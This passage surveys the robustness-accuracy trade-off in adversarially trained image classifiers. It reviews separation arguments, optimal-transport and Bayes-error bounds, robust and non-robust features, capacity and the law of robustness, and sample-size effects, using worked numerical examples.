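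A few exceptions to r-separation would not matter much. Suppose the classes become r-separated once inputs with a total probability of $p$ are removed. The classifier built from the remaining inputs then has a robust error of at most $p$ over the whole distribution, so its standard error is also at most $p$. Robustness could therefore make a loss of 6 percentage points of standard accuracy unavoidable only if at least 6% of the data violated the separation condition.

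Yang and colleagues also trained networks as a proof of concept, to show that standard architectures can represent accurate and robust classifiers. These networks reached the following accuracies:

| Dataset | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| SVHN | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 99.99% |

However, the training procedure had access to the test images, which Yang and colleagues call an "unfair advantage". The results are good evidence that the networks have enough capacity to fit these images robustly, but they are not evidence of accuracy on new ones. When Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network without the test images, it had only 83.51% standard accuracy and 43.51% robust accuracy.

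### Lower bounds from optimal transport

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated the lowest possible robust error directly from distances between examples. Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the best way to match one distribution to another. Here, the best matching pairs as many examples as possible with an example of the other class that is within $2\varepsilon$.

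As in the striped example, an attack makes any classifier wrong about at least one example in each pair within $2\varepsilon$. Bhagoji and colleagues match as many of these pairs as possible, using each example only once. Suppose there are 2,000 images in each class and 200 from each can be paired. The transport cost $C$ is then 0.9, and the lowest possible robust error is

$$\frac{1 - C}{2} = 5\%$$

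By their Theorem 1, some classifier achieves this minimum exactly. The theorem covers any distribution with two equally common classes, under mild technical conditions.

They applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes per dataset: threes and sevens from MNIST, and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the bound for CIFAR-10 was zero up to a radius of about 0.2, more than six times the usual radius. For MNIST, it stayed at zero until the radius reached 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image uniformly grey.

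Yang and colleagues cite these bounds to support their conclusion, but the bounds are the same kind of evidence as their own, from fewer images. A threshold of about 0.2 means the closest cat and horse in the sample were about 0.4 apart. Across all ten classes and the full CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance but not increase it. A sample also underestimates the lowest robust error on average, because one can choose the classifier that does best on that sample.

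Bhagoji and colleagues analysed Gaussian classes, for which they knew the whole distribution, and found a trade-off whenever the best classifier depended on the attack radius. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further bounds of this type, some of which use the geometry of classes with many features. Such bounds are difficult to apply to photographs because nobody knows the distribution that photographs come from.

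The bounds are still useful for judging trained networks. Against ℓ2 attacks, the networks that Bhagoji and colleagues adversarially trained made more errors than the bound required, even on the images used to calculate it. The distances between classes cannot explain the extra errors on those images. The gap grew with the attack radius and was especially large for CIFAR-10, where training no longer converged above a radius of 1.5.

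### Ambiguous labels

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, object to the separation argument because some photographs do not have one certain label. They point out that the people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10H dataset disagreed about more than a third of them. Blur, compression or an unusual angle can remove the information needed to tell a cat from a dog. If the same image can have either label, the two classes overlap and the theorem of Yang et al. does not strictly apply.

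But ambiguity creates a trade-off only if an attacker can also move inputs into regions where a different label is more probable, as in the Gaussian and striped examples.

Zhang and Sun tried to measure this effect. They averaged each class distribution over the attack region, which makes the classes spread out and overlap more, and calculated how much error the extra overlap should cause. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, they give an upper limit of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's answer is proven correct under every allowed perturbation. The best certified result they cite is 62.84%, from 2023.

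On the synthetic Moons task, where the distribution is known, the limit was 85.72% and the trained network reached 84.24%. The distribution of CIFAR-10 is unknown, so it had to be estimated by kernel density estimation, which replaces each example with a smooth bump and adds the bumps together. The width of the bumps affects how much the estimated classes overlap, so the limit for CIFAR-10 depends partly on how the distribution is estimated.

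More fundamentally, the formula does not always give a valid limit on robust error. It counts every input near one particular decision boundary as an unavoidable error, although a different classifier might put the boundary elsewhere. In the striped example of Zhang, Xing and colleagues, with an attack radius of 0.3 band widths, the formula gives an unavoidable robust error of 60%, but a constant classifier has a robust error of only 50%.

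The CIFAR-10 figure is also doubtful because the adversarially trained network of Tsipras and colleagues had a measured robust accuracy of 69.92% at the same radius, above the supposed limit. A limit on every classifier must apply to a network's true robust accuracy, even if no one can certify it. However, the measurement used PGD, which can overestimate robustness, so the network's true robust accuracy could still be within the limit.

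Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter definition, under which a classifier fails on an input if any label that could occur nearby differs from its answer. The classifier would then fail completely on an image that is a cat with 99% probability and a dog with 1%. Under this definition, robust accuracy on Moons fell from 84.24% to almost zero, and Zhang and Sun suggest that researchers may need to rethink the requirement. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies a weaker requirement, that a classifier resist most perturbations instead of all. It proves that the resulting lower bound on error corresponds to ordinary robustness within a much smaller region.

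### Training on robust and non-robust features

Distances between images do not reveal which features networks use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied this by changing the training data. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, they define a feature as any function $f$ from an input to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the first average below is positive, and robustly useful if the second is also positive:

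$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Their first experiment tried to keep only robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented both images similarly in its second-to-last layer. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image it now matched. The starting image was unrelated to that label, so its other features should not have helped predict the label.

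Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good standard accuracy and substantial robust accuracy on the original test set, though it was less robust than the adversarially trained network used to make the images. When Ilyas and colleagues made the images with an ordinary network instead, training on them gave good standard accuracy but almost no robustness. Whether ordinary training produces a robust network can therefore depend on the data.

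In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to keep only non-robust features. They chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary network predicted that class, and labelled the image with it. A perturbed photograph of a dog might still look like a dog but have the label "cat". In one version, they chose the target class at random for each image. In the other, they gave all images of the same original class the same new label.

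They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is especially striking because the visible shapes were consistently paired with the wrong class during training. A network that had learned those pairings would do badly on the test set, so the networks must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

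Adversarial perturbations computed for one network often fool others, and Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because different networks learn similar non-robust features. To support this, they trained five architectures on the data with rule-based labels. When the same architectures were trained normally, those that had reached higher test accuracy in the first experiment were fooled more often by perturbations made for the original network.

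### Challenges to the experiments

A perturbation towards the target class might also add a little robust information about that class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such information can account for a small amount of test accuracy when the target is random. This information can't explain the results with rule-based labels, because there the robust features mostly indicate the wrong class.

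Another objection is that features can meet the definition of a feature in unexpected ways, which *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) discusses. For example, adding a useful, robust feature to a useless, fragile one can give a combination that is useful and non-robust. An attack on this combination would change only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues reply that networks trained on such perturbations would not do well on the original test set, but their networks did.

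Some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and training on them does not produce an accurate classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of network weights. Ilyas and colleagues claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability, and accept that there may be others.

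Their experiments support half of the explanation that Tsipras and colleagues proposed for the trade-off, by showing that photographs contain non-robust features that predict the label. They do not test the other half, that robust features alone cannot give equally high standard accuracy. Robust and non-robust features may both predict the label without either set being necessary.

### Why ordinary training uses non-robust features

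Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, even one an attacker can change. It can therefore produce a vulnerable classifier even when a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. Ilyas and colleagues give an example of this, and a small change to the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues gives a simpler one.

Suppose the first feature always equals the label, and each of 10,000 other features always equals 0.03 times the label. The two classes are 2 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so they stay well separated under an attack of radius 0.06. A classifier that uses only the first feature is always right, with or without the attack.

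Suppose we train a linear classifier by gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero. The weights grow in proportion to the features, so the first has a weight of 1 and each of the others has a weight of 0.03, up to a common factor. On an unchanged input, the first feature contributes 1 to the score for the correct class and the others together contribute $10{,}000 \times 0.03^2 = 9$, so the classifier makes no mistakes. But an attacker with a radius of 0.06 can reverse the sign of the small features, which changes their contribution to −9 and makes every answer wrong. More data would not help, because all examples of a class are identical.

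Adversarial training solves this problem. As in Theorem 2.2 of Tsipras et al., the best solution uses only the first feature, but here it loses no standard accuracy.

Non-robust features can explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable even on well-separated data. They can explain why adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unchanged images only if the remaining robust features are insufficient to classify those images or the network fails to learn them well.

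## Classifiers too simple or too small to be robust

A task can have a classifier that is both accurate and robust even if no model of a given kind can represent it. Preetum Nakkiran proposed this explanation for the trade-off in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. He assumes that robust image classifiers exist, since people seem to recognise images robustly, and suggests that the models researchers use may be too simple to represent one. The trade-off would then come from the choice of model class, and more data would not remove it.

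### A task with no robust linear classifier

In Nakkiran's first construction, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of $n$ features independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The attacker may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 1/2$.

Suppose there are 40,000 features. Their sum has mean $800y$ and a standard deviation of 200, so its sign matches the label 99.997% of the time. But the attacker can move the sum by 20,000 by changing each feature by 0.5, which makes practically every answer wrong. If each feature instead changes by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, the sum still has the correct sign 99.994% of the time.

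So far, the features behave like the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. But each feature here is exactly 1 or −1, and a change of 0.5 can't turn one into the other. A classifier can therefore undo the attack completely by rounding each feature to the nearer value before adding the features up.

No linear classifier can match this. A linear classifier adds up the features with fixed weights, and the attack lowers its score for the correct label by half the total size of the weights. It stays correct under attack only if the features that point to the correct label carry more than 75% of that total. On average they carry at most 51%, so this can happen for at most 0.51/0.75 = 68% of inputs, which limits every linear classifier to 68% robust accuracy however many features there are.

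| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\varepsilon = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 51% | 51% |
| Sum of 11 features | 52.7% | 3.8% |
| Sum of 40,000 features | 99.997% | practically 0% |
| Sum of 40,000 features after rounding | 99.997% | 99.997% |

The first three rows show a trade-off among linear classifiers. Nakkiran proves a general version of it for classifiers that add up some subset of the features, so that every weight is 0 or 1:

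$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) + R_{\text{std}}(f)^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

Here $\gamma$ is a positive constant that does not depend on the number of features. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the classifier adds up $k$ features. It is wrong when all of them are wrong, so its standard error is at least $0.49^k$. Its robust accuracy is at most about $e^{-0.115k}$, because far more of the features than usual would have to agree with the label, and this becomes less likely as $k$ grows. Both bounds shrink exponentially in $k$, so the robust accuracy is at most a power of the standard error. With the numbers above, $\gamma$ is about 0.16, and a classifier with a standard error of 0.001% has at most 16% robust accuracy.

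### When robustness requires solving a hard problem

Nakkiran concedes that the example may be unsatisfying because rounding makes the classifier only slightly more complex. In his second construction, the robust classifier is exponentially more complex than the accurate one. Let $z$ be a random string of $n$ zeros and ones, and let $g$ be a function that labels each string 0 or 1. The input consists of $z$ and one extra feature, $\varepsilon g(z)$, and the correct label is $g(z)$.

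A classifier that uses the extra feature is always right on unchanged inputs. But an attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can change that feature from 0 to $\varepsilon$ or from $\varepsilon$ to 0, so a robust classifier must compute $g(z)$ from the string itself, which rounding recovers if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. If $g$ is a random function, the classifier would in effect need a table with an answer for every string. For strings of length 100, that is $2^{100}$ answers, or about $10^{30}$.

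A classifier with the full table makes no mistakes, with or without an attack. A classifier without the table can either use the extra feature, which gives perfect standard accuracy and no robustness, or ignore it and guess. Nakkiran also gives a version in which the easy clue is hidden in the differences between features, so no single feature stands out.

He accepts that functions this hard are unlikely to occur in nature, but the argument applies as long as $g$ is too hard for the models in use, such as networks of a certain size. The constructions prove that simplicity alone can cause a trade-off. They give no reason to think that ordinary networks, which are far more flexible than linear classifiers, can't recognize photographs robustly.

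### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate a model's size to its smoothness. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, here the largest change in the model's output per unit of ℓ2 distance between any two inputs. Suppose a model has $p$ adjustable parameters and the training set has $n$ examples with $d$ features each. Some of the variation in the labels is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the model's mean squared error on the training set is below $\sigma^2$ by an amount $\Delta$, then with high probability

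$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A model with about $n$ parameters may be able to fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order $\sqrt{d}$. A model that fits them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with $d$, needs on the order of $nd$ parameters.

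The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy a property called isoperimetry, which holds for high-dimensional Gaussians and for points spread evenly over a sphere. It means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore can't often be near +1 and also often near −1, so at least one of these events has a probability below roughly $e^{-d/L^2}$. If the labels are +1 and −1 at random, the chance that this function fits all $n$ of them is below roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is at most $e^{p - nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

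About $nd$ parameters are also enough, because one can define a function with a smooth bump at each training example by storing the examples and their labels, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers. Bubeck and Sellke also show that distillation, which trains a small network to copy a large one, can improve the relation by only a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The wide residual network that Yang and colleagues used has about 56 million parameters, a little over a third of that. However, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. If the effective dimension were 100, $nd$ would be 5 million and the same network would be about 11 times the required size.

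The law's constants are another reason for caution. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the law with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. With the formula's unknown quantities set to 1, the bound forces the Lipschitz constant above 1 on CIFAR-10 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters. So $nd$ describes how the required size grows, but it is not a proven minimum for CIFAR-10.

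### Smooth fitting and standard accuracy

The law limits how smoothly a model can fit noisy training labels, but not its accuracy on new inputs. Suppose the correct label is the sign of one feature that is never close to zero, but a random 10% of the recorded labels are wrong. A classifier that outputs this sign can be smooth with very few parameters, and no classifier matches more of the recorded labels on new examples. The law applies only to a model that also fits some of the wrong training labels, which doesn't improve accuracy on new examples.

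Bubeck and Sellke need the noise because without it a small, smooth model might fit the data perfectly. They note that one could avoid the law by stopping training once the model's error reaches the noise level. Image benchmarks have few random label errors, so they tentatively count the difficult part of the task as noise. For MNIST, this is a couple of per cent of the images.

The theorem also assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that small changes to them have limited effects on the output. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to inputs without isoperimetry. A classifier with a large Lipschitz constant can still be robust, because robust accuracy depends only on its behavior near real inputs, and the steepest place, which determines the constant, may be far from them.

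### Experiments with larger networks

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of different widths on MNIST. Bubeck and Sellke estimated from Mądry's chart that robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and then rose slowly to about 95% at 3 million.

With 60,000 images and an assumed effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust model needs about 1 to 10 million parameters. This estimate is much closer to the experimental results than the classical rule of one parameter per example. But the range is wide, and Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiment also used ℓ∞ attacks and measured accuracy on test images, whereas the law concerns ℓ2 distances and the fit to training labels.

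They similarly estimate that ImageNet requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming an effective dimension about a hundred times lower than the number of pixel values. The robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so they conclude that those networks may have been too small. However, they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would reduce the requirement to about 560 million parameters. They warn that such estimates may be too low, because data spread over a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions.

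Testing whether network size affects standard accuracy requires comparing robust and ordinary training in the same networks. Yang and colleagues did this on MNIST with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Their smaller network has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the larger has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The last column of the table gives a local measure of steepness averaged over test images, so lower values mean a smoother network. TRADES uses a weight of $\beta = 6$.

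| Network | Training method | Accuracy on training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Standard | 100.00% | 99.20% | 59.83% | 67.25 |
| Smaller | Adversarial training | 99.98% | 99.31% | 97.21% | 8.84 |
| Smaller | TRADES | 97.50% | 97.54% | 93.68% | 2.87 |
| Larger | Standard | 100.00% | 99.51% | 86.01% | 23.06 |
| Larger | Adversarial training | 99.98% | 99.48% | 98.03% | 6.09 |
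| Larger | TRADES | 99.61% | 99.59% | 98.73% | 1.36 |

TRADES lowered the smaller network's standard accuracy by 1.66 percentage points. The larger network classified only eight more unperturbed test images correctly with TRADES than with standard training. It was also smoother than the smaller network. This is what one would expect if the smaller network lacked the capacity to be both smooth and accurate.

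The training accuracies support this reading, because poor generalisation can't explain errors on the training images. With TRADES, the smaller network mislabelled 2.5% of its training images even when they were unchanged, although the same architecture fitted all of them under standard training.

But the smaller network can be robust without losing that much accuracy. Adversarial training gave it 99.31% standard and 97.21% robust accuracy, both higher than with TRADES. Its architecture can therefore represent a better classifier than the one TRADES found, so the loss depended on both the training objective and the network's size. The evidence is limited because Yang and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the two networks differ in depth and design as well as size.

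More capacity helped less in a harder task, steering a simulated car from camera images. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) found that after adversarial training with large perturbations, a convolutional network with 7.7 million parameters drove better than one with 440,000. A vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with only 2 million parameters also drove better than the smaller convolutional network, so size was not the only thing that mattered. None of the networks trained against the largest perturbations drove safely, even without attacks during the test drives.

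### Fitting neighbourhoods instead of points

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that deep networks can fit even randomly labelled images perfectly. A model that flexible hardly seems too simple, and they attribute the trade-off to limited training data instead.

One reply is that fitting random labels requires the right answer only at the training points, while a robust network must give the right answer throughout a neighbourhood of each point, which can take many more parameters. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) compare the two requirements for two well-separated classes and networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Earlier researchers had proved that about $\sqrt{n}$ parameters are enough to fit any $n$ separated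 points. Li, Jin and colleagues prove that fitting the points' neighbourhoods takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters in general, and that about $nd$ are enough when the attack radius is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes.

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{n}$ is 224, $\sqrt{nd}$ is about 12,400 and $nd$ is 154 million. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they are not actual network sizes, but they show how far apart the two proven limits are. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) shows that the number of parameters needed depends on the ratio of the attack radius to the distance between classes. When this ratio is small enough, fitting neighbourhoods takes no more parameters than fitting points. As the ratio rises, more parameters are needed.

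The difference in difficulty may also help explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that a network trained only to fit the original points will favour simple features and ignore complex robust ones.

For CIFAR-10, however, measurements support Raghunathan and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 99.84% standard accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on its training images, and its errors were mainly on new images. The same architecture fitted almost all the neighbourhoods when the test images were included in training. Even if PGD overstates these figures somewhat, a network this large seems able to fit most of the neighbourhoods as well as the points.

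### Networks that are robust on new inputs

Capacity could still be the problem if robustness on new inputs requires far more of it than robustness on the training set. Li, Jin and colleagues prove that this happens in the worst case. For some tasks, any network with low robust error on new inputs needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $d$, even though a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly. The result holds for arbitrarily small attack radii.

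Nakkiran's second construction shows how this can happen. The extra feature alone separates the classes, so a linear classifier is perfectly accurate. The strings are also far apart, so a robust classifier exists. But that classifier has to encode the label of every string, and the number of strings doubles with each added digit. A network with a modest number of parameters can robustly fit a training set of a few thousand strings without learning the labels of the others.

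Li, Jin and colleagues show that if the inputs vary in only $k$ independent ways, the required size is exponential in $k$ instead of $d$. They conjecture that limited expressive power, rather than a weakness of training algorithms, keeps robust accuracy on new images low.

Photographs may be much easier to classify robustly than these worst cases. The same paper warns that, without further assumptions about the data, even ordinary accuracy on two well-separated classes can require an exponentially large network. Real networks of moderate size classify photographs accurately, so photographs must have helpful structure that such bounds ignore. That structure might make robust classification easier too.

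### What remains for unrestricted classifiers

If simplicity is the cause, the trade-off should shrink when classifiers can be arbitrarily complex. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how much can remain in two-class tasks when the attack radius $\varepsilon$ is small. It compares the region of inputs that the Bayes classifier assigns to one class with the region that the most robust classifier assigns to it. The two regions are within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ of each other if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a distance of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners.

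They use the Hausdorff distance within a bounded part of the input space. This is the largest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point in the other. It measures how far apart the regions get, but not how many inputs receive a different label.

In the earlier example of two bell curves with 80% negative inputs, the most robust threshold is 0.693 at a radius of zero. It shifts by 0.007 at a radius of 0.01 and by 0.077 at a radius of 0.1, roughly in proportion to the radius, as the theorem predicts for a smooth boundary. The increase in standard error is smaller, of order $\varepsilon^2$.

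Corners move farther because cutting one off shortens the boundary. Rounding off a corner over a distance $r$ reduces the boundary error by order $\varepsilon r$ and raises the standard error by order $r^3$. The two changes balance when $r$ is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Ignoring constants, a corner can therefore move by roughly 0.1 at a radius of $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

The theorem applies only to classes that blend into each other. Their probability densities must be continuous, and at least one must be positive at every point. Near the Bayes boundary, the difference between the densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. These conditions exclude both the stripes of Zhang and colleagues, where the label changes abruptly, and classes with empty space between them. If the classes of photographs are separated in this way, the theorem does not apply to them.

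### Why this does not contradict Tsipras et al.

Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the result as being about linear classifiers. Greater classifier complexity therefore can't reconcile the two results.

The attack radius and the constants explain this. The bound of Morris and colleagues is $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times a constant that depends on the distribution, so it is most informative when the distribution stays fixed and the radius becomes very small. Tsipras and colleagues instead tie the radius to the distribution by assuming that the radius is at least $2\eta$.

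In their example with 10,000 weak features and $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the Bayes classifier mostly follows the average of the weak features, while the robust classifier follows the first feature. Some inputs in the Bayes region are therefore a distance of about 1 from the robust region. A constant of 17 would be enough to allow this, and the constant can grow in proportion to the number of features. At smaller radii, the conflict in their example also fades. (Strictly speaking, the new theorem doesn't cover this distribution at all, because the first feature takes only two values and so has no continuous density.)

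The bound is also weak for images because they have many features. For a smooth boundary, the constant is typically a multiple of the number of features, $d$. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, $d\varepsilon$ is about 95, but no two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance. Unless the remaining factor is below about 0.01, the bound doesn't limit how far apart the two regions can be.

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, in which the classifier minimises the robust error on $n$ examples. This version also requires both labels to be possible throughout a bounded region. The gaps between examples in that region must be smaller than the attack radius, so the number of examples required grows exponentially with $d$. Up to logarithmic factors, it is of order $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ for boundaries with corners and slightly more than $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ for smooth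 ones. With two features and a radius of 0.1, these are about 1,000 and 10,000 examples respectively. With the dimension of CIFAR-10 and its usual attack radius, the number is more than $10^{6900}$.

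## Too little data and training that generalises badly

A training algorithm may fail to find a good robust classifier even if one exists and the network is large enough to represent it. The training set may be too small to determine which classifier is right, or the algorithm may produce one that fits the training set but generalises badly. In both cases, more data or better training would reduce the trade-off.

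### Robust accuracy needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) compares how many examples standard and robust learning need. In a simple version of its model, each input has $d$ features, and each feature has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner doesn't know which class has the positive mean for each feature.

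When $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, a single training example is enough for high standard accuracy, however many features there are. In the same setting, high robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of radius $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, and no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, ignoring constants.

Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The learner multiplies each training example by its label (+1 or −1), averages the results and uses the averages as the weights of a linear classifier.

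| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | practically 0% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 9% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 86% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 99.9% |

Each weight is the correct value, 1 or −1, plus noise from the training examples. On unchanged inputs, the noise in the 10,000 weights mostly cancels out, but an attacker can exploit every weight, including its noise. With one training example, the weights have an average size of 4.9, so the attacker can lower the score for the correct class by about 24,000, which is more than the average score of 10,000. With 20 examples, the average size is 1.35 and the attacker can lower the score by only 6,800.

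With a hundred times as many features, and $\sigma$ raised accordingly, one example would still be enough for high standard accuracy, but high robust accuracy would require about ten times as many examples as before.

This can help explain why robust accuracy is low, but it doesn't explain why robust training lowers standard accuracy. In this model, a learner with enough examples finds a classifier that is almost perfect on both measures.

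### When correctly labelled data raise the error

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even when a perfect robust predictor exists, the model can represent it, and every perturbed example has the correct label. They studied linear regression without noise, where the output is exactly a weighted sum of the features. They used fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training chose the set with the smallest Euclidean length.

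Suppose there are three features and the true weights are $(1, 0, 2)$. The only training input is $(0, 0, 1)$, with output 2. Standard training sets the third weight to 2 and the other two to 0, because the training data contains no information about them.

If we now add the input $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct output, 1, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the shortest solution is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The first weight is closer to its true value, but the second was correct before and is now wrong.

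Whether this raises the standard error depends on how much each feature varies. Suppose the first two features have mean 0 and variances of 1 and 4, and are uncorrelated. The standard error is the average squared error, so an error in a weight contributes its square times the variance of the feature:

$$\text{before: } 1 \times 1^2 + 4 \times 0^2 = 1, \qquad \text{after: } 1 \times 0.5^2 + 4 \times 0.5^2 = 1.25$$

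If the second variance were 3, the error would stay at 1, and if both variances were 1, it would fall to 0.5.

Perturbing the original example can have the same effect as adding a new one. Changing $(0, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 1, 0.5)$ leaves the true output at 2, and a predictor that is right at both points must have first and second weights that add up to 1.

### What Theorem 1 says

Theorem 1 of Raghunathan et al. gives the exact change in standard error for any training set and any correctly labelled extra data. It divides the weights that standard training misses into a part that can be learned from the extra data and a part that remains unknown. Learning the first part removes its contribution to the error, but also removes any partial cancellation between the two parts. The standard error rises if the lost cancellation is larger than the contribution removed.

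In the example, standard training misses the weights $(1, 0)$, which are the sum of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$. Each part alone would cause an error of 1.25, but together they cause an error of only 1 because their errors on the second feature, which has high variance, cancel out. The extra data allow training to recover the first part but not the second, so the error rises to 1.25.

Raghunathan and colleagues give three conditions, any one of which guarantees that extra data do not raise the standard error:

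- All features have the same variance and are uncorrelated.
- The original and extra data together determine all the weights.
- The extra data are a single point along a principal direction of the input distribution, such as $(1, 0, 0)$ or $(0, 1, 0)$ in the example.

Under the first condition, training penalises large weights in the same proportions as the standard error penalises wrong ones. The second condition explains why more data can remove the conflict. In the example, adding one suitable input would determine both unknown weights and reduce the standard error to zero.

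They also prove that error can increase a lot only if the true weights are sufficiently longer than those standard training finds. The problem therefore arises when the true function is more complicated than a few examples suggest.

Their second example shows this. The true function is a staircase, and most inputs lie at the left edge of a step. The model fitted in training is a cubic spline, the smoothest curve through the training examples. Standard training on a few steps produces a straight line that keeps rising and is nearly right at later steps. If the training data also include perturbed inputs within each step, the curve must flatten out there. It can then stay flat after the last training example and miss all the later steps. In one version with flat intervals, adding the perturbed inputs multiplies the standard error by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square of the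 number of steps.

Training a deep network doesn't necessarily produce the weights with the smallest norm or the smoothest curve. The regression example proves that limited data can cause a trade-off even when the data distribution doesn't force one, but it doesn't show that this happens in image networks.

### Robust self-training

In linear regression, one can remove the conflict by using unlabelled inputs to measure which mistakes matter most. Carmon and colleagues and other researchers proposed robust self-training in 2019 to improve robust accuracy. It has two steps:

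1. Train a standard model on the labelled data.
2. Use this model to label additional inputs, then train a robust model on both the original data and these inputs.

The second step penalises the robust model for disagreeing with the standard one on typical inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, the resulting predictor's standard error is no higher than the standard predictor's. Its robust error also equals its standard error, so attacks don't increase its error.

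In the three-feature example, robustness requires the first two weights to add up to 1. The standard weights are $(0, 0)$, and with variances of 1 and 4, the average squared disagreement with the standard model is $w_1^2 + 4w_2^2$. The weights that meet the requirement with the least disagreement are $(0.8, 0.2)$. They are closer to the truth because a large second weight would cause more disagreement than an equally large first weight.

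Suppose an attacker may add $(1, 1, -0.5)$ to any input, which never changes the true output, and the first feature is normally distributed. The results are then:

| Method | First two weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | $(0, 0)$ | 1 | 2.40 |
| Training with perturbations | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
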